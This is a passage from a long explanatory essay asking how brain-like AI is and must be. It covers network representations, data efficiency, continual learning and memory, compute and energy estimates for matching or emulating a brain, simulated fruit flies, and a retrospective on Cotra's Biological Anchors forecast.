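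In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete reported that the result depended on details of the design. They trained more than 11,000 networks on similar tasks. Most learned to track position, but only about a tenth of those developed grid-like units. The networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Lattices tended to appear when the designers gave each simulated cell a ring of suppressed activity around its spot, which Schaeffer and colleagues considered unrealistic. The width the designers chose for these spots also set the spacing of the lattice.

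Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied that grid cells appear reliably under exactly the conditions their earlier mathematical theory predicted. This is a good answer to the charge of fragility, and the theory may well help explain why real grid cells exist. But the networks still aren't a clear case of unprompted resemblance, because their designers had put simulated brain cells into the training task, and whether a lattice appeared depended on how they did it.

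### Resemblance beyond human ability

Nearly all of this evidence concerns internal representations, one of the six ways an AI could be brain-like. The exceptions are the findings on reading times and on which parts of a picture networks rely on. These concern behaviour, and in both cases the most capable networks have become less like people. A match in representations is weak evidence of a shared architecture, since very different designs reach similar scores. It is no evidence of a shared material, low-level mechanism or learning algorithm. It also does not show that an AI has human motives, even if a language model has internal patterns that represent emotions.

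The Platonic Representation Hypothesis also doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be like a brain. Even if Huh and colleagues are right that capable systems converge on an accurate model of reality, a human brain can approach that model only as far as its senses, energy supply and lifespan allow. A system that came closer would have to differ from the brain wherever the brain's model is wrong or vague, and might resemble other superintelligent systems more than it resembled us. The plateaus in vision and language are compatible with this, but they could equally mean that networks have found shortcuts, like the watermarks, that don't make their models of reality more accurate.

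Today's networks also learn mostly from things people made. Text reflects human categories, and photographs show what people thought worth photographing. Huh and colleagues add that developers often aim for human-like systems. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from people rather than from the world, and a system that learned mainly from its own experiments could resemble the brain much less. The brain comparisons have mostly involved small models with open designs, so they can't show whether a system like GPT-6 Astra is more or less brain-like than its predecessors.

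## Must AI copy the brain to learn from less data and keep learning?

A language model may develop brain-like representations, but it learns them in a way no animal could. It trains on more text than a person could read or hear in tens of thousands of lifetimes, and then it stops learning. Some researchers think AI needs so much data and stops learning because it lacks a learning method that the brain has. If they are right, AI might have to copy that algorithm, but not the brain's chemistry.

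### The case for a missing algorithm

Byrnes has argued this in most detail. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026), he writes that if intelligence turns out to need hormones, programmers can "code up some virtual hormonal signals". Likewise, he argues, when a biochemical trigger makes a lasting change to a synapse or to a gene's activity, the equivalent in a program is a variable that changes under certain conditions. He thinks AI lacks the procedure by which the cortex learns, probably an undiscovered kind of model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns how the world responds to its actions, then uses that model to find actions that lead to reward.

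Byrnes doesn't count language models as AGI. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quotes a related argument from Byrnes that a real AGI would fit into an economy quickly, as skilled immigrants do. Byrnes is answering the common claim that businesses are slow to adopt any new technology.

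*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that the missing algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for a brain fit into a small genome. People invented farming and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah. With no change to that design, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours. Byrnes expects an AI with such an algorithm to overtake language models, probably in 5 to 25 years and with far less computing power.

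An obvious objection is that someone would have found this algorithm by now. Byrnes replied in 2025 that the Riemann hypothesis might have an elegant proof even though nobody had found one, despite a $1 million prize. The language model Claude has since found a proof, after a non-mathematician on Anthropic's staff asked it to try. That makes it harder to defend Byrnes's doubt that language models will be more than useful tools in the search for the new algorithm. The proof affects his company test less, because a company lacks the clear goal of a mathematical problem. That test will also be slow to settle, because companies take years to grow.

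Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image-recognition networks, expects a change of method for a different reason. He thinks text carries too little information about the physical world. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) reproduces his calculation that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in more than 50 times as much data as a large language model's training text contains. He favours systems that learn to predict the world from richer data such as video. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes one that he developed with Ying Wang and others. It can adjust its predictions while it plans, for instance when an object weighs less than expected.

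Richard Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning, told Patel in 2025 that language models learn to predict what a person would say, but not what will happen when they act. Developers have answered part of this criticism by training models with rewards for correct answers, but that feedback normally ends when training does.

### Words, tokens and pictures

A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person has heard about 200 million by adulthood, assuming 2,000 words an hour.

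| Learner | Language it has learned from |
|---|---|
| Child of 12 | About 100 million words |
| Young adult | About 200 million words |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion tokens |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion tokens |

A token is slightly shorter than a word on average, but the gap is too small to affect this comparison. Llama 4 Scout trained on about 400,000 times as much language as the child heard. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes the difference as about four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give a difference of more than five.

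The essay nevertheless argues that most of the gap comes from comparing unlike things. A child hears the word "zebra" while looking at a zebra, and already knows a lot about animals and objects. The author therefore corrects LeCun's calculation and extends it to the age of 12:

eyes: 12 million bits per second × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

text: 40 trillion tokens × 4 bits each = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

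By this count, the child receives about 15 times more information than the model. But what a child sees changes little from moment to moment, and the calculation doesn't fully allow for this repetition. Patel puts everything a person senses by adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand, so neither is much of a guide to how much useful information the senses provide.

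Patel and Byrnes, who replied to the essay, make a better objection. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, but people born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else, so the amount of sensory data can't explain much of human intelligence. The senses could still matter in a way that depends less on the amount of data, since a blind child also handles objects and learns what happens when she drops them.

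### What a learner starts with

People also bring a lot of knowledge to a new task. Dubey and colleagues (2018) altered a simple video game so that its ladders, monsters and platforms no longer looked like what they were. When they hid the main visual clues together, players took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of under two. A learning program that had never relied on most of those clues was largely unaffected.

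This makes the usual comparison with self-driving cars unfair. A teenager needs 20 or 30 hours of practice, but only after 16 years or more of seeing and moving. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system. Small computers also hold the cars back, according to the essay. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights, whereas a brain has thousands of times as many synapses.

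Byrnes accepts that the teenager's earlier life counts, but argues that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author thinks an enlarged version of an existing method might manage it with about two years of varied driving experience, but puts the chance at only about 60%. Until someone tries, Byrnes has the stronger argument, because he is describing something people can already do.

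Evolution might have supplied some of the missing training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters, and with four possible letters, each holds two bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes

That is even less than the 3 gigabytes Patel gives, while the largest models take up terabytes. Evolution can't have stored anything like their weights in the genome, but it could have stored a good learning rule, a useful starting structure and a set of rewards.

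Patel adds that educated people don't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, while AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill. Trained language models have a good starting point too, so this suggests that a good starting point doesn't fully explain why people learn from less data. But Patel gives no measurements, and language models can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, so they sometimes learn quickly when the new material resembles what they know.

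The brain's chemistry probably does help people learn from few examples. Burke and colleagues' mice needed far fewer pairings of tone and sugar when the pairings were further apart, and their dopamine responses changed at a similar pace. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggests that innate rewards, such as those for food, company and novelty, explain much of our efficiency. Programs can have such rewards without the chemistry. To make a program curious, for example, a designer can add a bonus to its reward:

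total reward = reward from the game + k × novelty

Here k sets how much novelty is worth. Agent57, which used such bonuses, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari collection, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. Human social rewards would be harder to write down, and Byrnes himself doesn't think rewards account for most of the gap.

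### Would a larger network need less data?

A brain has about 150 trillion synapses. The essay compares this with a rumoured 10 trillion weights in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and suggests that people may learn from less data partly because their networks are larger. A formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law, relates a language model's loss to its size and its data:

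loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Patel points out that because N and D appear in separate terms, a larger N can make up for only a limited amount of missing data.

The limit follows from the researchers' estimates, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If developers divide their computing between size and data in the best way, the size term is β ÷ α = 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network has no size term at all. Its data term could therefore be 1.82 times as large for the same loss, which means that it would need less data by a factor of

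1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. Either figure is tiny compared with the gap of 400,000, and he concludes that humans must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

The writer Gwern disputes this in the discussion of *Scaling hypothesis 2*. The formula describes transformers that researchers trained in one particular way, to save computing rather than data. Researchers have already improved data efficiency about tenfold by penalising large weights more heavily, training repeatedly on the same text and combining several networks. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes going much further by training enormous networks on little data with very large learning steps. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and memorise little, but might end up with a more general understanding.

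Gwern is right that a formula fitted to one training method can't set a limit for all others. But Patel can fairly ask for evidence that another method would do tens of thousands of times better, and the proposal hasn't been tested at anything near the scale of a brain. The comparison is also flawed for both sides, because language models predict the next word better than people do, so no child ever reaches the loss that the formula measures. People evidently reason well without so low a loss, so the formula can't show how much data a machine would need to reason like a person.

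### Learning from imagined experience

Developers have had little reason to make AI learn from less data while the internet supplied so much of it. They have done better where data is scarce. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play, its median score across 26 Atari games was 1.29 times the human level. It still did far worse than people at some games that require long exploration, scoring 100 in *Private Eye*, where people score about 70,000.

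Dreamer 4 learned a model of *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised entirely inside that model. It was the first program to obtain diamonds without playing the game during training, and it far outperformed earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. A simpler method also helps with language. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns before any text, and it then learned from text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster.

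Byrnes doesn't think the comparison with people becomes fairer if a program's practice is imagined. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would still think that number mattered if all but a hundred had taken place "in its head". People usually take in little else while replaying a memory, so they have no time for millions of extra games. This is a good argument that such programs don't learn as people do, but it doesn't matter much to an engineer with too little data and plenty of computing power.

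Machines can also make up for inefficient learning because, as Patel notes, a developer can train a model once and use what it learned in billions of sessions, whereas every human driver has to learn from the beginning. A very inefficient learner can therefore still be worth training for a common job. Inefficiency matters more for rare jobs and new situations, where nobody has collected the data yet, and in robotics, where millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for complex, open-ended work.

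### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

The other gap is in learning over time. When a network trains on a second task, it often loses the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An imaginary network with a single weight, w, shows why:

loss on task A = (w − 3)²

loss on task B = (w + 1)²

Training on task A brings w to 3. Training on task B then moves it to −1, which raises the loss on A from 0 to 16. The second formula has no penalty for losing what the network learned from the first. A large network has enough weights to handle both tasks, but ordinary training on B isn't designed to find a solution that also preserves performance on A.

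Loss of plasticity, the decline in learning that NeuMoSync was built to prevent, is a separate problem. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear network can achieve, even though the later tasks were no harder. The researchers prevented most of the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units.

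Brains are good at learning from little data and at continuing to learn, partly because of slow chemistry. Lasting memories depend on new proteins, which cells make over hours by changing which genes are active. Dopamine affects which memories survive, as Jeong and colleagues found when their mice lost an old association. The hippocampus also replays recent experience, which may help the cortex store it.

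Engineers can imitate replay and reset units without anything like a brain chemical. NeuMoSync and the multi-rate memory in Hope are closer to the brain and also help, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. The NeuMoSync tests also suggested that loss of plasticity may be a smaller problem for the largest models.

### Engineered memory

Companies mostly avoid both problems by freezing a model's weights before they evaluate and release it, as Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains. Engineers have several substitutes for learning during use.

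*Long context* means giving the model more text at once. The model can use anything in its input without changing its weights, but it has to compare every token with all the earlier ones. In a basic transformer, a thousand tokens require about 500,000 comparisons in each attention operation, and a million tokens require about 500 billion.

*External memory* consists of notes that the model writes and later reads. When its input is nearly full, the model can also replace the text with a summary and continue. *Retrieval* is similar but searches a larger store. A program turns the question and each document into vectors, finds the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's, and adds them to the input.

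*Periodic retraining* is the only one of these that changes the weights. Developers collect new data, train again and release an updated model. Retraining can teach a model a whole new subject, but not until the next round, and each round is expensive.

These methods had become very useful by late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 fell by more than a third when the model could keep only the notes it chose, which shows both how much memory can help and how much notes leave out. In a smaller example from *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a saved note about apples when it was irrelevant to the conversation, while Claude ignored it. The essay predicts that better memory and longer inputs will become a fairly good form of continual learning during 2026 and 2027.

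According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that continual learning may be easier than it seems, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. But *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026), published that November, still describes the usual language model as trained once and then frozen.

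### Can notes replace learning?

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that better notes will never be enough for continual learning, since keeping track of information is different from acquiring new ways to think. No set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert, because the teenager wouldn't understand them. Similarly, someone from 30,000 BC with a database of 1,000 textbooks couldn't invent a better laser sensor without years of study that changed his brain.

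To test this, Byrnes proposes training a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its input. He predicts that the model could not go beyond what the books say. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices, and each idea depends on several others. A transformer has a limited number of layers to work through these steps before it produces a token. For the next token, it starts again at the first layer with the same weights.

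A reader replied that the model can write down what it has worked out, so the next pass can start from a clear explanation. The model also stores its internal activations for earlier text, which might serve much the same purpose as changed weights. Byrnes answered that the model's own explanation would be as hard for it to understand as the rest of the textbook. The stored activations don't fully solve the problem, because early layers can use only the activations that early layers have produced.

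Nobody has run the experiment. Its outcome matters because written reasoning clearly lets models take more steps than they have layers, but it is uncertain whether they can build a whole new subject this way. The mathematics that models did in 2026 doesn't settle the question, because they had seen most of the relevant concepts in training. Sometimes it is also hard to tell where an idea came from. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI prompted its model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, after hearing about a method that he and Alpöge had developed. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

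Even if Byrnes is right about notes, engineers can change the weights without imitating the brain. In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana introduced Doc-to-LoRA, in which one network reads a document and immediately writes a small addition to another network's weights:

new weights = W + B × A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 table, it has about 16.8 million entries. B and A can be narrow tables with only 65,536 entries in total, so the addition takes little compute to produce and little memory to store. Byrnes doesn't consider this real continual learning, because he wants a system that can keep building new knowledge on top of old for years.

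Language models have also begun to edit weights directly. Daily Baltic's *AI model repairs weaker system by changing a fraction of its weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 131,072 of the roughly 800 million weights in a small Alibaba model, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose sixfold. Liu describes an open model with 27 billion weights that edited itself, without gradients or further training, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. Its accuracy kept rising over eight sessions.

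So far these edits have corrected faults more than they have added knowledge. Astra did not teach the smaller model any new mathematics. According to *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026), the model in the self-editing experiment found an internal pattern that distinguished its finished answers from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern. This is much less than learning linear algebra from a textbook, but the model made a lasting improvement to itself by a method no brain uses.

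## How much computing would match a brain, chemistry included?

People have tried for decades to estimate how powerful a computer would need to be to match a brain. The answer depends on whether the computer has to copy the brain's workings or only match its results, because copying usually takes far more operations. A pocket calculator can divide two numbers with a tiny fraction of the operations needed to simulate the neurons of a child doing the same division.

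### Doing what a brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tries to estimate how much computing would be enough for any mental task a person can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and measures computing in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

He compares the problem to building a bridge. If the only bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough to build one, but a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, a count of the brain's operations gives an amount of computing that should be enough with the right software, but it doesn't establish the minimum.

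His main method is to add up the work of the brain's mechanisms. What happens inside a cell affects the rest of the brain only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model can leave out everything that doesn't change them. The signals that neuroscientists study most are spikes arriving at synapses, which gives

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each × operations per spike

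A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith puts the average rate at 0.1 to 1 spike per second, partly because spikes use so much energy that the brain couldn't afford many more. A spike might need only one operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving cell's voltage, or as many as 100 if the model also has to capture learning and other complications. The estimate therefore runs from

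10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³

to

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

He gets the same range for the separate job of working out when each neuron fires.

Three other methods serve as checks. Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer could do the work of the retina with 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The research group AI Impacts compared how fast brains and computers move information, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Physics also suggests a ceiling. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase no more than about 10²² bits a second.

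Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match a brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. The most interesting evidence for a figure that high comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network had seven layers and needed about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, which comes to 2 × 10²¹ for 10¹¹ neurons. But they suspected that a smaller network would be enough, and they were trying to predict individual spikes very precisely. Predicting a system can also take far more computing than the system itself could do, as when a supercomputer forecasts a hurricane.

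Carlsmith's estimate can be roughly checked against today's AI. A language model needs about two operations per weight for each token it produces. If Claude Mythos has the rumoured 10 trillion weights and uses all of them every time, it needs 2 × 10¹³ operations per token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the true figure may be lower. At the speed of normal speech, about 200 words or 400 tokens a minute, 2 × 10¹³ operations per token is roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. This is well inside Carlsmith's range, although the model doesn't have to control a body or keep learning while it works.

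### What the slow chemistry adds

These figures cover spikes and learning, but not the rest of what neuromodulators, neuropeptides and glia do. Carlsmith accepts that they affect how people think and act, but doubts that they add much to the computing needed. Most of them are slow, and many act on groups of cells, so a program could update them less often and use one number for many cells. Neurons also release neuropeptides fairly rarely. A neuron may have to fire several hundred spikes to release one packet, and cells that make oxytocin release about one packet every few seconds.

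Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so they would roughly double the total computing required if each needed as much as a neuron. Carlsmith suspects that neurons do most of the brain's computing, because by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

Some of the experts he consulted were less sure. Adam Marblestone thought it was hard to rule out that slow signals take a lot of computing simply because there are so many of them. Eve Marder said neuroscientists separate fast processes from slow ones partly because their experiments and computers are limited, and that the two actually interact.

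The disagreement depends on how many places in the brain have their own levels of each chemical signal, as a simple calculation shows. If there are 10¹⁴ synapses, with one spike a second at each and 10 operations per spike, simulating the spikes takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the program also tracks 100 chemical signals, updating each level once a second with 10 operations, that adds 1,000 operations a second for every place that has its own levels.

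| What the program tracks | Number of places | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁵ |
| 100 chemicals in each cube of tissue 0.1 mm wide | About 10⁹ cubes | 10¹² |
| 100 chemicals at each neuron | 10¹¹ neurons | 10¹⁴ |
| 100 chemicals at each synapse | 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁷ |

Simulating the chemistry takes only a tenth as much computing as simulating the spikes if the program tracks one set of chemical levels per neuron, but a hundred times as much if it tracks one set per synapse. Updating the levels at every synapse only once a minute would still take about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, more than the spikes take. So the signals' lack of spatial detail is a stronger reason than their slowness to expect the chemistry to need little computing.

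Neuroscientists haven't settled how finely the levels of these chemicals vary from place to place. In brain slices, serotonin faded within about a micrometre of its release site, so neighbouring synapses could receive quite different amounts. But a short reach means that each release affects few synapses, and a program can skip the others. If every neuron released one packet every three seconds, and each packet affected 100 synapses at 10 operations each, the program would need only about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second. The figure of 10¹⁷ is therefore probably too high, unless the chemicals interact in ways that need constant updating everywhere.

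A program could simulate a brain's chemical links without storing each one. If peptides linked a third of all pairs of neurons in a human brain, as they may in the worm, there would be more than 10²¹ links. But the program could store just the level of each peptide in each place, and let every cell there respond to that level.

Memory may be a bigger problem than speed. Storing 100 chemical levels for every synapse, at one byte each, would take 10,000 terabytes. Storing 100 for every neuron instead would take 10 terabytes. *More than MACs* estimates that the strengths of a brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest of the 170 AI systems in its survey has 0.288 terabytes of memory, so it would take at least 200 such systems to store the synapse strengths and about 35,000 to store the 100 chemical levels for every synapse.

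### Simulating how the brain does it

Whole brain emulation is more demanding, because the computer has to reproduce a brain's behaviour by reproducing its inner workings. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a plan for it in 2008 and estimated the computing needed at several levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures for a human brain running at normal speed:

| Smallest thing in the model | Operations per second |
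|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Concentrations of the cell's small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The top and bottom rows differ by 28 powers of ten, and 25 of those come from adding molecules to a model that already has spikes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs around 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. A thousand of them could in principle run the spiking model, but the model with molecular concentrations would need ten billion. Chirimuuta's argument that copying a brain isn't feasible is much stronger if an emulation needs that level of detail. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, most people expected the right level to lie somewhere between these two models. The computing needed still varies by a factor of ten million across that range, and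 people who attend such workshops may be unusually optimistic.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews what has happened since. It uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to show how matching a brain's outputs differs from emulating the brain. The model might write just like that person, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it wasn't there.

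A lack of data is now a bigger obstacle to simulating a brain than computing power. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a mouse brain made of fairly simple model neurons needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single chip can manage, although no single chip has the 1 to 2 terabytes of memory required. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with enough precision to pick out single spikes. Computing power helps little without data, even for a worm with 302 neurons. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the behaviour of those neurons.

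Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Reconstructing each one cost an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mapping a mammal's brain is still a huge job. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $200 million to $300 million for imaging a mouse brain, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing. Better AI has since greatly reduced the cost of those corrections.

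Researchers know less about the brain's chemistry than its wiring. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all the existing wiring maps, show little about which transmitters and receptors a synapse has. Sensors that work in a living brain can detect only a small fraction of its hundreds of chemical signals. Zanichelli and colleagues say that most models still leave out neuromodulation, and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They want researchers to find out by collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies.

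The online summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that researchers could faithfully capture brains of under a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

### Simulated flies

Most of the recent excitement has been about fruit flies. The simplest simulations of a fly's brain use "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which follow a short rule at every step:

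V ← V + (resting voltage − V) × leak + sum of the strengths of synapses that just received a spike

V is the neuron's voltage, and the leak is a small fraction that pulls it back towards rest. When V passes a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. Each synapse is a single number, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits.

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking and grooming itself, controlled by a network like this. The network had 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, based on a real fly's connectome. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that works on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon had combined existing models, and that the simulated brain seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord to control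 its body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) adds that the simulated fly can't form memories, because nothing in the model lets it learn. A basic integrate-and-fire network also lacks glia and changing levels of dopamine or peptides.

In September, researchers released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* that programmers soon had simulated flies playing *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and found that most did not run the full loop from the fly's senses to its movements. The creator of one that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* admitted that the demonstration was overtrained on a single song and made little use of what the fly saw.

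Convincing behaviour is poor evidence that a simulation works like the animal. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill, Bingni Brunton and two others connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the realism came from the training, not the connectome.

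Comparing a model with recordings from real neurons is a better test. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model that Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented in November. The team connected each of a digital fly's 96 leg muscles to its motor neurons, and connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to their corresponding neurons. When the team prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn.

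Kyllmann and Keesey acknowledge in *Connectomes* (2026) that better wiring diagrams won't supply the missing chemistry by themselves. The most chemically detailed fly map still has this problem. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2025) used image recognition to predict which neurons release dopamine, serotonin and other transmitters, and identified many of the cells that release hormones. But when they calculated how strongly each neuron influences every other, they counted only synapses, so a peptide that drifts from one cell to another has no effect in their calculation. That may be acceptable for simulating a few seconds of walking, but simulating how a fly behaves when it is hungry or has just lost a fight would probably require more of the chemistry.

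### Watts and joules per word

The brain runs on about 17 to 20 watts, while a single H100 can use 700. By this measure the brain is far more efficient. But a watt is a rate, one joule per second, and doesn't take account of how much work gets done in that second. *More than MACs* therefore compares the energy that people and language models use for each word. At 200 words a minute, a person uses

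20 joules per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

The 12 language models in the comparison used clearly less than this on ordinary AI chips. A chip can use more power than a brain but less energy per word, because it produces many more words in the same time. For example, a chip that draws 700 watts and produces 1,000 words a second across all its users uses 0.7 joules per word.

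The chip's advantage depends on serving many users at once, which engineers call batching. The energy per token is roughly

energy per token = m + k ÷ b

where b is the number of requests the chip handles together, k is the energy it takes to fetch the model's weights from memory, and m is the extra energy for each request. If k were 10 joules and m were 0.1, a single user would cost 10.1 joules per token, but 100 users would cost only 0.2 joules each. A brain is efficient with just one user.

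This way of counting overstates the energy the brain uses for speech, since it includes all the energy spent on seeing, hearing and running the body. It can also understate the energy models use to answer a question, because they often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer. A fairer test would compare the energy a brain and a model need to do the same task equally well.

The brain does better when the comparison is between single operations. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive 0.7 spikes a second, it performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI systems fall short of the lower figure, though some that use less precise numbers reach or pass it. This comparison treats everything a synapse does as one multiplication. If a computer had to track 100 chemicals at every synapse, at 10¹⁷ operations a second, it would need about 100 H100s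 to keep up with one brain. These would draw 70 kilowatts, thousands of times the brain's 20 watts. A computer can still be more efficient than a brain when it doesn't have to imitate how the brain does a job.

People also need far less energy to learn than the largest AI models do. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 25 years of life take about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train a fairly small language model with 10 billion weights. Training the largest models takes thousands of megawatt-hours, but that training energy can be spread over everyone who uses the model.

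### Forecasts based on the brain

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used his research in a 2020 forecast called Biological Anchors. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when developers would have that much. Her five "anchors" were guesses based on biology, such as the computing power of a human brain, or all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She gave each a weight, and her central forecast for AGI was the 2050s.

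In February 2026, the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed Cotra's forecast. She had been roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her large mistake was expecting better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of how much less computing newer networks needed to match a 2012 image classifier. That was an easy target by then, and efficiency improves faster at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

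The mistake mattered because it compounds. In a simplified version of the model,

years until AGI = log(computing needed ÷ computing available) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms) as developers had in 2020. Reaching that level would take 22 years at the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected, but 12 years at the actual rate of 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its forecast moved to 2030.

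Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and thought a new approach to AI would probably make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that researchers would find better methods before the 2050s if existing ones were going to take that long. The retrospective concludes that no such break had happened by early 2026, and that progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky was still right to expect AGI sooner than she did, but the reason was that existing methods improved so quickly.

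The figure for algorithms also lends some support to his distrust of the anchors. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the computing needed to match a person at a given task falls to a ninth in two years, while the brain stays the same. An estimate based on the brain can show that a certain amount of computing should be enough, as Carlsmith intended, but not how much developers will need.

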